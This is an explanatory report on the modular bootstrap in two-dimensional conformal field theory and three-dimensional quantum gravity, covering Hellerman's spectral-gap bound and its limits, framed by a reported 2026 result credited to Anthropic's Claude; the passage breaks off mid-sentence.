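# The modular bootstrap problem solved by Anthropic's Claude in November 2026

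## The announcement and the physics behind it

On 17 November 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced that its model Claude Fable 5.2 had solved two open problems about black holes. Both bear on quantum gravity, the still missing theory that would unite gravity with quantum mechanics. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 solves two open problems* (2026), Claude solved the first by completing a calculation about the Hawking-Page transition, a sudden change that accompanies the formation of black holes. The second problem, the subject of this report, belongs to the modular bootstrap, a technique physicists use to test candidate theories of quantum gravity by checking whether the energies in a theory are consistent with one another. Claude found the exact value of the strongest bound that the simplest version of this technique can yield on the mass of the lightest object other than a graviton.

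Anthropic had released Fable 5.2 eight days earlier. The launch post, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), listed the two black hole problems among the results of prerelease testing. Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, but Fable has stronger safeguards against misuse. It is less clear which model to credit for the Hawking-Page calculation, because its preprint names only an internal Claude research model and gives no version, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Credits Claude Fable 5.2 for Weak-Coupling Physics Result* (2026).

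The two problems also differ in age. The calculation that Anthropic says physicists set up more than 20 years ago is the Hawking-Page one, which EconoTimes traces to a 2003 study. The physicist Simeon Hellerman derived the first modular bootstrap bound in 2009, although a closely related bound in pure mathematics, on how densely spheres can pack, dates from the early 2000s.

### Why three dimensions

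Einstein's general relativity describes gravity as the curvature of spacetime and works very well for stars and galaxies. Quantum mechanics works just as well for atoms and particles, but the two theories do not fit together. Matter curves spacetime and also obeys quantum mechanics, so an electron that is in two places at once should have some definite effect on the geometry around it, but neither theory has a rule for what that effect is. The gap is harder to ignore with black holes. In the 1970s Jacob Bekenstein and Stephen Hawking found that a black hole has an entropy proportional to the area of its horizon, the surface from within which nothing can escape. Entropy normally counts the microscopic arrangements that look the same from outside, but in general relativity a black hole has no such arrangements.

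The standard recipe for turning a classical theory into a quantum one runs into problems when applied to Einstein's equations. The recipe replaces ordinary quantities with operators, and the order in which operators are multiplied matters, so a single classical theory leads to several inequivalent quantum theories. The physicist Jonathan Oppenheim explains this problem in *Has AI come for quantum gravity?* (2026) and adds that nothing guarantees that the resulting quantum theory has general relativity as its classical limit. In four spacetime dimensions, the successive quantum corrections to gravity also diverge. To absorb the infinities, physicists must keep adding new constants that only experiment could fix, which leaves the theory able to predict very little.

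Physicists therefore look for a simpler setting that keeps the hard part of the problem, and gravity in three dimensions (two of space, one of time) is a good one. Witten (2007) made the most influential case for it in *Three-Dimensional Gravity Reconsidered*. In three dimensions there are no gravitational waves, and any two solutions of Einstein's equations without matter look the same in a small enough region. The problem of infinities disappears for the same reason. A smaller object, the Ricci tensor, determines the full curvature of a three-dimensional spacetime, and Einstein's equations without matter make the Ricci tensor a constant times the metric, the quantity that measures distances. Any correction term that a calculation might require therefore reduces to a constant times the volume of spacetime. Such a term only changes the value of a constant already in the theory.

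That constant is the cosmological constant, the energy density of empty space, and its sign matters. With a positive constant, which is probably the case in the real universe, nobody knows how to define precisely measurable quantities in quantum gravity, so it is unclear what to calculate. With a constant of zero, physicists would normally calculate how particles scatter, but three-dimensional gravity on its own has no particles to scatter and no black holes. With a negative constant, there is something well defined to calculate. A negative constant also allows black holes, which is why the mathematical review *Moonshine* (2014) singles this case out. Witten wrote that the model might be "our best chance for a solvable model with quantum black holes". In two dimensions a horizon is just two points, so nothing corresponds to its area, while in four dimensions gravitational waves interact with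 each other and put an exact solution out of reach.

### A theory on the boundary

Empty spacetime with a negative cosmological constant is called anti-de Sitter space. It has constant negative curvature, with a scale set by a single length, the radius ℓ. One can picture the three-dimensional version as a solid cylinder with time running along its axis. Because of the curvature, a massive object thrown outward always falls back towards the middle. The surface of the cylinder is a two-dimensional spacetime, a circle extended through time.

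According to the AdS/CFT correspondence, which Juan Maldacena proposed in 1997, a quantum theory of gravity inside the cylinder is equivalent to a theory without gravity on its surface. Every state of one is a state of the other, with the same energy. Nobody has proved the correspondence in general, but it has passed many tests. For three-dimensional gravity, it turns the vague task of solving the theory into the mathematical task of finding the matching theory on the surface.

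The surface theory is a conformal field theory (CFT), a quantum theory that looks the same at every length scale. The standard example is the Ising model, a grid of tiny magnets that each point up or down. At one critical temperature, the grid has patches of aligned magnets of all sizes, so a photograph of it would not reveal the magnification. The CFT that describes this critical state is among the simplest and is useful for introducing the vocabulary.

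The *central charge*, c, measures how many degrees of freedom a two-dimensional CFT has. The critical Ising model has c = 1/2. A single free massless field has c = 1, and because central charges add, 24 independent copies of it have c = 24. Waves on a circle can travel left or right, and each direction has its own central charge. The two are equal throughout this report, so c stands for either one.

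The *scaling dimension*, Δ, belongs to an operator, meaning a quantity that one could measure at a point. It fixes how fast the correlation between two such measurements fades with distance r, namely as 1/r^(2Δ). In the critical Ising model the direction of a magnet has Δ = 1/8, so the correlation between two magnets falls only to about 84 per cent of its value when the distance doubles. Each operator also corresponds to a state of the theory on a circle. On a circle of circumference 2π the energy of that state is

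E = Δ − c/12.

The second term is the energy of the vacuum, the state with Δ = 0, and it comes from putting the theory on a finite circle. For the Ising model, the vacuum has energy −1/24, and the state that corresponds to the magnet operator has energy −1/24 + 1/8 = 1/12.

Most operators in a two-dimensional CFT can be derived from others using the theory's infinite-dimensional symmetry, the Virasoro algebra. Acting with the algebra on one operator produces a tower of others whose dimensions exceed the original's by whole numbers. The lowest-dimension operator in a tower is a *primary*, and the rest are its descendants. The critical Ising model has exactly three primaries: the vacuum operator with Δ = 0, the magnet direction with Δ = 1/8 and the local energy with Δ = 1. Its *spectral gap*, Δ₁, is the dimension of the lightest primary above the vacuum, which is 1/8. Another example is the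 monster theory, a CFT with c = 24 whose symmetries form the monster, the largest sporadic finite group. *Three-dimensional AdS gravity and extremal CFTs at c=8m* (2007) notes that this theory has 196,884 operators of dimension 2, of which one is a descendant of the vacuum and the other 196,883 are primaries.

All of these quantities have a meaning inside the cylinder. The link between c and gravity is older than the correspondence itself. In 1986 David Brown and Marc Henneaux examined how three-dimensional gravity behaves far from the centre of anti-de Sitter space and found the Virasoro symmetry there, with central charge

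c = 3ℓ/2G,

where G is Newton's constant, which in three dimensions is itself a length. A large c means a universe far wider than the length at which quantum effects scramble its geometry, so gravity is weak and nearly classical. At c = 24 the radius is only 16 times G, and gravity is strongly quantum.

Empty anti-de Sitter space corresponds to the vacuum. The descendants of the vacuum are gravitons only in a limited sense. They are ripples at the boundary, because gravitational waves cannot cross the interior in three-dimensional gravity. Each new primary corresponds to a new kind of object. For example, an ordinary particle of mass m corresponds to a primary with Δ close to mℓ, provided the particle is heavy compared with 1/ℓ and light compared with a black hole.

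### The lightest black hole

In 1992 Máximo Bañados, Claudio Teitelboim and Jorge Zanelli found black holes in this theory. For some years nobody had expected them in a theory this simple. The BTZ black hole, named after its discoverers, has a mass M, a spin J, a horizon (a closed curve, since space here has two dimensions) and an entropy proportional to the horizon's length.

The three-dimensional black hole also has a minimum mass. In ordinary four-dimensional general relativity, a black hole can in principle be arbitrarily light. In three dimensions, a light object removes a wedge from the space around it without forming a horizon, so a circle drawn around the object is shorter than it would be if the object were absent. The wedge widens as the mass grows, and a horizon can form only once the wedge reaches the full 360 degrees.

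The scaling dimension at which this happens takes two lines to work out. A BTZ black hole must satisfy Mℓ ≥ |J|, so the lightest one does not spin and has M = 0. On the same scale empty space has negative energy, −c/12, exactly the vacuum energy of the CFT on its circle. Since Mℓ is the energy E = Δ − c/12, setting M to zero gives

Δ = c/12.

For example, a theory with c = 240 has its vacuum at energy −20 and its first black holes at energy 0, which is Δ = 20. The calculation is classical, so the black hole states begin near c/12 rather than exactly there. Quantum corrections can move the threshold by an amount that does not grow with c, which matters little when c is large.

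At the threshold, the horizon has zero length and the entropy is zero. Above it, the number of states grows very quickly. For a black hole without spin, the entropy is S = 4π√[(c/12)(Δ − c/12)], and the number of states is roughly e^S. In the example with c = 240, a black hole at Δ = 40, twice the threshold, has an entropy of about 251 and so around 10^109 states. A satisfactory quantum theory of three-dimensional gravity has to account for all of these states.

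### Pure gravity

In a theory of pure gravity, the energies between the vacuum and the lightest black holes contain only gravitons. In a theory with matter, particles fill part of this range. The question is how heavy the lightest object other than a graviton can be or, in the language of the boundary theory, how large Δ₁ can be for a given c. Making this gap small is easy, since any light particle will do it. Making it large requires removing everything the theory can do without, and it is not obvious how much can be removed before the theory stops being a consistent quantum theory.

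The extreme case is pure gravity, a hypothetical three-dimensional theory containing only gravitons and black holes. In such a theory, only gravitons lie below the BTZ threshold, and Δ₁ is near c/12. No one knows whether such a theory exists. A proof that every CFT with large c must have a primary well below c/12 would rule out pure gravity with nearly classical spacetime.

In a 2007 paper, Witten proposed what the theory might be. He began with a restriction on the ratio ℓ/G, which can take any value in classical gravity. A theorem of Alexander Zamolodchikov shows that the central charge c is constant in any continuously varying family of two-dimensional CFTs. Since c = 3ℓ/2G, the ratio cannot vary continuously either, so quantum gravity in three dimensions can make sense only at particular values of ℓ/G.

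To guess which values of c to consider, Witten used the fact that three-dimensional gravity can be rewritten as a gauge theory, the kind of theory that describes electromagnetism and the nuclear forces. He doubted that this version worked as a full quantum theory, because it allows configurations in which the geometry degenerates and seems to have far too few degrees of freedom to explain the entropy of a BTZ black hole. He still used it as a source of hints. With what he admitted was "a small sleight of hand" in choosing the gauge group, he arrived at c = 24k, where k is a whole number. At those values the CFT might split into two independent halves, one for left-moving waves and one for right-moving waves, and Witten assumed that it does.

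That assumption makes the problem solvable. In each half, the vacuum has energy −c/24 = −k, and the graviton states above it follow from the Virasoro symmetry. These states alone violate modular invariance, a consistency condition that every CFT must meet, so the theory must contain others. Witten took the others to be black holes and assumed that they appear only above the BTZ threshold, which is at energy 0 for each half. Exactly one consistent list of energies then exists for each k, as the mathematician Gerald Höhn had found earlier for other reasons. The first new primary in that list has dimension k + 1, the highest that consistency permits for one half. CFTs with this property are called *extremal*.

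For k = 1, the list of energies is that of the monster theory, which Igor Frenkel, James Lepowsky and Arne Meurman had constructed in the 1980s. Mathematicians believed that there are 71 CFTs of this one-sided kind with c = 24. Seventy of them have additional symmetries, which correspond to additional force fields in the gravity picture, and the monster theory is the only one without them. Witten therefore proposed it as the dual of pure gravity at the most negative cosmological constant possible. In this proposal, the 196,883 primaries of dimension 2 create black holes when combined with suitable partners from the other half.

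The count of states gives the proposal some support. The logarithm of 196,883 is about 12.19, while the Bekenstein-Hawking formula gives 12.57 for a black hole at that energy. The formula holds only when gravity is nearly classical, so close agreement would be surprising at k = 1. At k = 4 the corresponding figures are 25.12 and 25.13. The agreement is partly expected, because the growth in the number of states follows from modular invariance, but it shows that the extremal lists contain the right number of states for black holes.

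The k + 1 refers to one half of the theory, not to the spectral gap of pure gravity. A black hole needs non-negative energy in both halves, so the lightest one in Witten's scheme has a total dimension of 2(k + 1), or c/12 + 2, which is close to the BTZ threshold. But a theory made of two independent halves also contains states with one half excited and the other in its vacuum. Their total dimension can be as low as k + 1, or c/24 + 1, and no classical BTZ black hole corresponds to them. For every k above 1, this puts Δ₁ below c/12. Witten's theories therefore have as few low-dimension states as a theory of two independent halves can have, but still slightly too many to meet the definition of pure gravity.

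The larger difficulty is that a consistent list of energies does not by itself give a theory. For k = 2 the list has 42,987,520 states at the first level above the threshold in each half, and Witten could not find a CFT that matched it. He tried to copy the construction of the monster theory, which starts from 24 free fields and a highly symmetric 24-dimensional lattice and removes the unwanted light operators. He had three suitable 48-dimensional lattices, and with each he could remove the unwanted primaries of dimension 1 but apparently not those of dimension 2.

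Opinion has varied on whether the theories exist at higher values of k. *Three-dimensional AdS gravity and extremal CFTs at c=8m* (2007) took the large number of lattices in higher dimensions as a sign that the missing theories plausibly exist. *Bootstrapping Pure Quantum Gravity in AdS3* (2016) examined a slightly relaxed version of the proposal, which also allows black holes of zero classical entropy, and found signs that no consistent theory of that kind exists for k of 4 or more. This weighs against the proposal at large k, which matters most because spacetime becomes classical only as k grows.

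All of this work starts from a guess about what pure gravity is and then looks for a theory to match. In 2009, Hellerman instead derived a bound on how large the gap could be in any two-dimensional CFT, without assuming a particular theory or a split into halves.

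## How modular invariance limits a theory's spectrum

*A Universal Inequality for CFT and Quantum Gravity* (Hellerman, 2009) derived this bound from *modular invariance*, a condition on the partition function, which is a quantity physicists first used to study heat.

### The partition function on a torus

A CFT on a circle of circumference 2π has a list of energies that begins with the vacuum. At temperature T, a state of energy E occurs with a probability proportional to e^(−E/T). Physicists usually write β for 1/T and define the *partition function* as the sum of these weights over all states:

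Z(β) = Σ e^(−βE).

This function determines the whole list of energies. At very large β, the vacuum contributes almost all of its value. If we subtract the vacuum's term, the next-lowest energy dominates what remains, and so on up the list.

Z(β) also has a geometric meaning. A state of energy E acquires the factor e^(−βE) when it evolves for an imaginary time of length β, and imaginary time behaves like one more direction of space. Summing over all states joins the end of this evolution to its beginning, so time, like space, becomes a circle, with length β. Together the two circles form a torus, the surface of a doughnut, which can be pictured as a flat rectangle measuring 2π by β with opposite sides glued together.

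Nothing about the rectangle marks one side as space and the other as time. If the side of length β is space and the side of length 2π is time, the calculation must still give the same number. In this second description the theory lives on a circle of length β and evolves for a time 2π. A CFT looks the same at every length scale, so one can enlarge the rectangle by a factor of 2π/β. The circle then has its standard length of 2π again, and the time becomes 4π²/β. Therefore

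Z(β) = Z(4π²/β).

*Numerical Methods in the Conformal Bootstrap* (2017) derives the equation the same way, by slicing the torus along one direction and then along the other and requiring the answers to match. For example, a theory must have Z(π) = Z(4π), even though π corresponds to a temperature four times as high as 4π does.

Full modular invariance also includes the operation of cutting the torus open, twisting one end by a full turn and gluing it back. Invariance under this twist only requires every state to have whole-number spin. Hellerman's derivation uses only the exchange of the two cycles.

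The vacuum's contribution, e^(βc/12), is not invariant under that exchange except at β = 2π, so a theory needs other states. A finite number of states is not enough. As β goes to zero, a finite sum approaches the number of states in it, while the other side of the equation, evaluated at very low temperature, grows without limit. Every CFT with a positive central charge therefore has infinitely many states.

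### From low energies to high ones

The same comparison also gives the number of heavy states. At low temperature the vacuum dominates, so log Z is close to cβ/12. The exchange turns this into a statement about high temperature, where β is small:

log Z ≈ π²c/(3β).

At high temperature, though, Z is a sum over an enormous number of heavy states, and the vacuum hardly matters. Standard thermodynamics gives the typical energy as E = π²c/(3β²) and the entropy as S = 2π²c/(3β). Eliminating β leaves

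S ≈ 2π√(cE/3),

which John Cardy derived in 1986. Since E = Δ − c/12, Cardy's formula is identical to the entropy of a BTZ black hole without spin. Andrew Strominger pointed out this agreement in 1997. It means that the boundary theory has the right number of states for black holes, whatever those states turn out to be.

Cardy's formula barely constrains the spectral gap, because in a given theory it holds only in the limit of high energy. Hellerman complained that no experiment at a fixed energy could falsify such a prediction. For example, the formula alone would not rule out a theory with c = 100 and no new primary below Δ = 1,000,000.

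Physicists have since extended the formula to lower energies by assuming that c is large and that the theory has few light states. According to *Sphere Packing and Quantum Gravity* (Hartman, Mazáč and Rastelli, 2019), it then holds for every Δ above c/6. Between c/12 and c/6 the entropy can vary from theory to theory, and the only general result is that it cannot exceed 2πΔ. The partition function is better constrained. *A universal inequality on the unitary 2D CFT partition function* (Dey, Pal and Qiao, 2024) describes how, in these theories, empty anti-de Sitter space filled with thermal radiation determines it when β is above 2π, and a black hole does so when β is below 2π. This switch is the three-dimensional version of the Hawking-Page transition. But all these results assume that there are few light states, and the question about pure gravity is how few there can be.

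### Primaries and their families

Most terms in Z(β) carry no new information, since the energies of descendants follow from those of their primaries. It is therefore useful to group the sum into families. With q = e^(−β), an ordinary primary of dimension Δ and all its descendants together contribute

χ_Δ(β) = q^(Δ − c/12) / [(1 − q)²(1 − q²)²(1 − q³)² ···].

Expanding the denominator gives 1 + 2q + 5q² + 10q³ + ···, so the primary has two descendants one unit higher in dimension, five descendants two units higher and so on. The vacuum has fewer descendants. The two operations that would raise its dimension by one are equivalent to moving it, and because the vacuum is the same everywhere, they produce no descendants. Its contribution χ_vac is the expression above with Δ = 0, multiplied by (1 − q)², which gives 1, 0, 2, 2 and 5 states at Δ = 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. The two states with Δ = 2 come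 from the stress tensor, the operator for the density and flow of energy, which exists in every CFT.

These formulas hold for c > 1 and for theories in which no primary other than the vacuum is purely left-moving or purely right-moving. Hellerman assumed both conditions, and neither restricts the result much. Physicists have already classified the theories with c < 1, and theories with additional purely left-moving or right-moving primaries have extra symmetries and tend to have smaller gaps. Witten's factorised theories have such primaries, and their gap of c/24 + 1 is well below Hellerman's bound.

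For each family, let Φ(β) be the difference between its contribution at β and its contribution at 4π²/β. Modular invariance then becomes

Φ_vac(β) + Σ ρ_Δ Φ_Δ(β) = 0 for every β,

where ρ_Δ is the number of primaries with dimension Δ, and the sum runs over all primaries except the vacuum. All of the functions Φ are known exactly. The unknowns are which dimensions occur and how many primaries have each of them. The unknown numbers enter linearly and cannot be negative, and the whole method depends on these two facts.

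### The argument by contradiction

Suppose that a theory has no primary between the vacuum and some dimension Δ*. The sum then contains only terms with Δ ≥ Δ*.

The next step is to choose a *functional* ω, a linear rule that turns a function of β into a number. Taking the function's value at β = 3 is one such rule, taking its slope at β = 2π is another, and any weighted combination of the two is a third. Because the rule is linear, one can apply it to the modular equation term by term:

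ω[Φ_vac] + Σ ρ_Δ ω[Φ_Δ] = 0.

Suppose that ω gives a positive number for the vacuum and a non-negative number for every Δ ≥ Δ*. The left side is then a positive number plus non-negative terms, so it cannot equal zero. The supposed theory therefore does not exist, and every theory with this value of c has a new primary below Δ*. One functional with these signs is enough to rule out a gap. A good functional may be hard to find, but anyone can check its signs afterwards. Riccardo Rattazzi, Slava Rychkov, Erik Tonni and Alessandro Vichi introduced this kind of argument in 2008 for CFTs in four dimensions.

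*Constraints on 2d CFT partition functions* (Friedan and Keller, 2013) describes the method geometrically. Each function Φ_Δ is like an arrow in a space with infinitely many dimensions. Adding these arrows with non-negative coefficients produces a cone, and the modular equation requires the arrow −Φ_vac to lie inside it. Raising the assumed gap removes arrows and narrows the cone, until at some point −Φ_vac falls outside. Whenever it is outside, the Farkas lemma implies that a flat plane separates it from the cone, and the functional is that plane. Searching for functionals is therefore as powerful as solving the equation directly.

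If no functional rules out a gap, the modular equation has a solution with non-negative coefficients, but this solution need not correspond to a CFT. Its coefficients ρ_Δ may be fractions, whereas in a CFT ρ_Δ is the number of primaries at dimension Δ and must be a whole number. A CFT must also satisfy conditions on its correlation functions that the partition function does not capture.

### What the argument assumes

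The first physical premise is *unitarity*, which requires probabilities in the theory to be positive and to add up to one. Unitarity makes every ρ_Δ a count of states, so it cannot be negative. It also rules out operators with negative dimension. Without unitarity, terms above the gap could have either sign and cancel the vacuum's contribution, however large the gap. Non-unitary theories occur in statistical physics. In the Yang-Lee model, for example, one operator has Δ = −2/5, so the state with Δ = 0 does not have the lowest energy.

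The theory must also have a single vacuum state. If it had two states with Δ = 0, it would be two separate theories added together. If it had no vacuum, the modular equation would lose the one term whose coefficient is known. One spectrum without a vacuum has dimensions Δ = (c − 1)/12 + p², where p takes every value from zero upwards with equal weight. Apart from a common factor that the exchange of cycles leaves unchanged, its partition function is √β times the integral of e^(−βp²), a product that is the same for every β. This spectrum is therefore modular invariant for any c, but its number of heavy states grows as though c were 1. Cardy's formula therefore fails, and there are far too few states to account for BTZ black holes.

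Solutions without a vacuum can weaken bounds even on theories that have one. *Modular Bootstrap Revisited* (2016) placed no restriction on primaries with spin and found no limit on the lightest spinless primary when c is 25 or more. The other primaries can become so numerous that the single vacuum state is negligible, and the spectrum then approaches one with no vacuum and no spinless primaries.

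The third premise is a discrete spectrum, with finitely many states below any given energy. A free field whose value can be any real number violates this premise, because the field has infinitely many states just above the vacuum. Z(β) is then infinite, and there is no lightest primary. Hellerman considered the premise mild, because discreteness is necessary for sensible thermodynamics and the bound also covers continuous spectra that are limits of discrete ones.

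Nothing in the list refers to gravity, string theory or supersymmetry, and c does not need to be large.

### Hellerman's derivation

Hellerman's functional uses only the behaviour of Z near the self-dual point, β = 2π, where the rectangle is a square and the exchange of cycles leaves β unchanged. If β is written as 2πe^s, the exchange turns s into −s, so Z must be an even function of s and all its odd derivatives must vanish at s = 0. Each of these derivatives gives a separate condition on the energies. Cardy had already used derivatives at this point to estimate dimensions in special cases. Hellerman found that the first and third derivatives were enough for a general bound.

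The proof is easiest to follow when the sum runs over all states, without grouping them into families. The first derivative gives

Σ E e^(−2πE) = 0,

which means that at the self-dual temperature the average energy is exactly zero. The vacuum has negative energy, so the other states have to balance it. The monster theory shows how this works. Its vacuum has energy −1 and contributes −e^(2π), or about −535.5, to the sum. The 196,884 states with energy 1 contribute 367.7, the 21,493,760 states with energy 2 contribute 149.9, and the states with energy 3 contribute 16.9. The remaining states supply the last 1.0.

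The third derivative gives a similar equation with an additional factor:

Σ E I(E) e^(−2πE) = 0, where I(E) = 4π²E² − 6πE + 1.

The two conditions pull in opposite directions. The excited states need enough positive energy to balance the vacuum in the first equation, but if they are all very heavy, the factor I(E) makes them outweigh the vacuum in the second. To make this precise, multiply the first equation by I(E₀), where E₀ = −c/12 is the vacuum energy, and subtract it from the second. The vacuum term disappears, which leaves a sum over excited states only:

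Σ E [I(E) − I(E₀)] e^(−2πE) = 0.

The graph of I(E) is a parabola with its lowest point at E = 3/(4π), or about 0.24. It therefore takes the value I(E₀) twice, once at the vacuum energy −c/12 and once at the mirror image of that energy, c/12 + 3/(2π). If all excited states had energies above the mirror image, every term in the sum would be positive, and the sum could not be zero. So at least one excited state has an energy of at most c/12 + 3/(2π). Adding c/12 converts energy to dimension, and the bound becomes

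Δ₁ ≤ c/6 + 3/(2π) ≈ c/6 + 0.477.

The monster theory has a vacuum energy of −1, which corresponds to c = 12 in these formulas. The limit on its first excited energy is then 1.48, and the actual value is 1.

This version has a serious weakness, which is that it counts descendants. Every CFT contains the stress tensor, with Δ = 2, so the result is empty as soon as the bound exceeds 2, which happens at c ≈ 9.1. Hellerman therefore repeated the argument with whole families in place of single states. The parabola becomes a slightly more complicated function, and the states missing from the vacuum's family add small corrections of order e^(−2π), or about 0.002. The logic stays the same, and for every c > 1 the result is

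Δ₁ < c/6 + 0.473695.

In the paper, the first term is one twelfth of the sum of the left and right central charges, which is c/6 when both equal c. The constant is 2/π − 1/6 + 2/(e^(2π) − 1).

### Comparison with the black hole threshold

For c = 12, the bound is 2.47 and the BTZ threshold, c/12, is 1. For c = 100, the bound is 17.14 and the threshold is 8.33. As c grows, the bound's constant term becomes negligible and the ratio of the bound to the threshold approaches two. The lightest BTZ black hole has a mass 1/(8G) above the vacuum, while Hellerman's bound allows the lightest new object a mass of up to 1/(4G), plus a correction that vanishes as the radius ℓ becomes large.

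The factor of two comes from the mirror image in the derivation. The vacuum is c/12 below zero energy, so some excited state must lie no more than about c/12 above zero. The BTZ threshold is at zero, halfway between the vacuum and that upper limit.

The bound was the first proof that no theory of gravity in three-dimensional anti-de Sitter space can consist of gravitons alone up to arbitrarily high energy. Pure gravity, with a gap of about c/12, is well within the limit, but so are theories with far fewer states than gravity seems to require. With c = 100, a theory whose first new primary had Δ = 17 would satisfy the bound, although the BTZ entropy formula predicts about 10^46 black hole states at that dimension and many others below it.

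### Why the slope could be lower

Hellerman did not know whether a bound growing as c/6 was the best possible, and saw reasons to doubt either answer. In every known example with a gravity dual, the number of primaries below the bound becomes infinite as c grows, which suggests that the bound is weaker than it needs to be. Witten's factorised theories and a class of supersymmetric theories also pointed to lower values, but both are unusual. In a factorised theory every correlation function repeats itself exactly after a fixed time, so a disturbance never dies away as it would near a real black hole. In the supersymmetric theories, symmetry protects the masses of the relevant states from quantum corrections. Without that protection, corrections might raise the mass of the lightest black hole by a sizeable factor, perhaps to 1/(4G). Nobody could calculate these corrections in general, so arguments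 from gravity could not settle the question.

However, this method cannot lower the bound below (c − 1)/12. Adding χ_vac(4π²/β) to the vacuum's contribution χ_vac(β) gives a total that is unchanged by the exchange of cycles. The added piece is equivalent to a continuous range of ordinary primaries, all with Δ of at least (c − 1)/12 and non-negative weights. This spectrum satisfies the modular equation, so no functional can rule it out. Friedan and Keller also proved this limit directly. For c = 100 it is 8.25, just under the BTZ threshold. The best bound for large c therefore has a slope between 1/12 and 1/6, and Anthropic announced its exact value in November 2026.

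Hellerman's proof used only two of infinitely many conditions, so the obvious way to improve on his result is to use more derivatives. This works well at moderate c. At c = 50, going from third to 43rd derivatives lowered Friedan and Keller's bound from 8.8 to 6.78. But they also found that for any fixed number of derivatives, the slope returns to 1/6 once c is large enough.

The bound again stops at the mirror image of the vacuum energy. When c is large, the relevant energies are large too, and taking the Nth derivative multiplies each state's weight by (−2πE)^N, apart from small corrections. Only odd derivatives occur, so the functional is approximately a polynomial in E with only odd powers. The best functional gives zero for the vacuum at E = −c/12, and an odd polynomial that vanishes there also vanishes at E = +c/12. The polynomial normally changes sign at E = +c/12, so the functional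 is negative just below that energy and the bound cannot drop any further. A polynomial that touches zero without crossing it would avoid this, but Friedan and Keller showed that the small corrections then make the functional negative nearby.

This argument fails if the number of derivatives grows along with c, because the corrections are then no longer small, so the order of the two limits matters. *Modular Bootstrap Revisited* first extrapolated to infinitely many derivatives at each value of c, then compared different values of c. The slope fell well below 1/6 and was still falling at the largest c for which the extrapolation was reliable.

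## The simplest version of the method and its best possible bound

How far the slope can fall depends on which consistency conditions a calculation imposes. Hellerman's calculation and Friedan and Keller's both required only that the partition function stay the same when the torus's two cycles are exchanged, and that the number of primaries at each dimension not be negative. Physicists call this version the *spinless modular bootstrap*. Anthropic describes it as the simplest version, and Claude found its exact limit.

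### What the spinless version keeps and discards

Choose a central charge c > 1. A candidate spectrum is a list of dimensions Δ > 0 with a weight ρ_Δ for each. It counts as a solution if no weight is negative and the sum

χ_vac(β) + Σ ρ_Δ χ_Δ(β)

has the same value at β and at 4π²/β for every positive β. The problem is to find how large the lowest dimension in such a list can be. Hartman and colleagues write Δ_V(c) for the answer, with V for Virasoro. Every CFT that meets Hellerman's assumptions supplies a solution, so its gap Δ₁ cannot exceed Δ_V(c).

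The list does not record spin. Each primary has a left-moving and a right-moving dimension, whose sum is Δ and whose difference is the spin. On tori made from rectangles, primaries with the same Δ contribute equally. Distinguishing their spins requires tori made from slanted parallelograms, where a state's contribution also depends on its spin. For example, a theory of eight free fermions with c = 4 has 192 primaries with Δ = 1 and spin 0, 28 with spin 1 and 28 with spin −1, but the spinless equation contains only the total, 248.

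Without spin, the calculation also can't use the condition from the full-turn twist, because the twist turns a rectangle into a parallelogram and the partition function is defined only for rectangles. Friedan and Keller knew that requiring whole-number spins would strengthen their bounds, but they had no effective way to do it.

The calculation also allows fractional weights ρ_Δ, which probably matters little at large c. *Modular Bootstrap Revisited*, by Scott Collier, Ying-Hsuan Lin and Xi Yin, points out that the number of primaries allowed at the gap grows exponentially with c, and rounding such a large number to an integer hardly changes it.

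Even a modular-invariant torus partition function does not guarantee that a CFT is consistent. Friedan and Keller list the complete requirements: four-operator correlation functions on the sphere must be consistent, and both the partition function and one-operator correlation functions on the torus must be modular invariant.

Dropping conditions can only add solutions, so the bound Δ_V(c) holds for every CFT but may be higher than the gap of any of them. At c = 1 the spinless bound is about 0.603, while the largest gap in any CFT with a discrete spectrum is 1/2. When Collier, Lin and Yin restored the spins, their numerical bound was c/6 + 1/3 for c between 1 and 4, which is exactly 1/2 at c = 1. At c = 2 their bound is 2/3, which a known theory attains, while the spinless bound is 0.739. The two bounds meet at c = 4, where both equal 1, and separate again above it. At large c, the numerics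 were not precise enough to show whether restoring the spins lowers the bound's slope.

### A toy version

A small puzzle has the same logical structure. Suppose that a "theory" is a collection of objects with whole-number dimensions 1, 2, 3 and so on. There must be three objects in total, and the squares of their dimensions must add up to 14. If n_Δ is the number of objects with dimension Δ, the two rules are

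Σ n_Δ = 3 and Σ Δ² n_Δ = 14.

We want an upper limit on the lowest dimension. A functional in this problem is a weighted combination of the two equations. Subtracting 16 times the first from the second gives

34 + Σ n_Δ (Δ² − 16) = 0.

If every object had a dimension of 4 or more, the left side would be 34 plus non-negative terms, which cannot be zero. So at least one object has a dimension of 3 or less. Subtracting 9 times the first equation instead gives

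13 + Σ n_Δ (Δ² − 9) = 0,

and the same reasoning shows that some object has a dimension of 2 or less. Both proofs are correct, but the second gives a better bound.

No combination of the two equations can bring the limit down to 1, because they have a solution whose lowest dimension is 2. The solution is n₂ = 2.6 and n₃ = 0.4, which gives 2.6 + 0.4 = 3 and 4 × 2.6 + 9 × 0.4 = 14. Since it satisfies both equations, it also satisfies every combination of them. The functional proves that the lowest dimension is at most 2, so the best possible bound is exactly 2.

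The number of objects must be whole, so a solution with 2.6 objects is impossible. The only whole-number solution has one object each of dimensions 1, 2 and 3, since 1 + 4 + 9 = 14. The true lowest dimension is therefore 1, while the best bound from linear reasoning is 2. Closing that gap requires the whole-number condition, which is not a linear equation and does not follow from any combination of the two rules.

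### Two searches that meet

A linear program is the task of maximising a linear quantity subject to linear equations and inequalities. For an assumed gap Δ*, the modular problem becomes such a program:

maximise ω[Φ_vac], subject to ω[Φ_Δ] ≥ 0 for every Δ ≥ Δ*.

The unknown is the functional ω. Multiplying ω by a positive number changes nothing essential, so one also fixes its overall size. A positive maximum rules out the assumed gap. One then lowers Δ* and repeats the calculation until the maximum reaches zero.

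Every linear program has a *dual*, a second linear program built from the same data. Here the dual searches for spectra, meaning non-negative weights ρ_Δ at dimensions of Δ* or more that satisfy the modular equation. The search for a functional and the search for a spectrum cannot both succeed for the same gap. A functional that excludes a gap of 10 shows that Δ_V(c) is at most 10, and a spectrum with a gap of 9 shows that it is at least 9. If a sequence of functionals and a sequence of spectra give bounds that converge to the same number, that number is Δ_V(c).

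Hellerman's proof needed only one functional with the right signs, but a proof that a bound is the best possible must cover all functionals. A single spectrum that satisfies the program's conditions and attains the bound is enough. The bound is the best possible only under those conditions, so *Modular Bootstrap Revisited* could lower it by adding spins without contradicting the spinless optimum.

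At the optimum, the functional and the spectrum determine much of each other. The functional now gives exactly zero for the vacuum, so the modular equation reduces to

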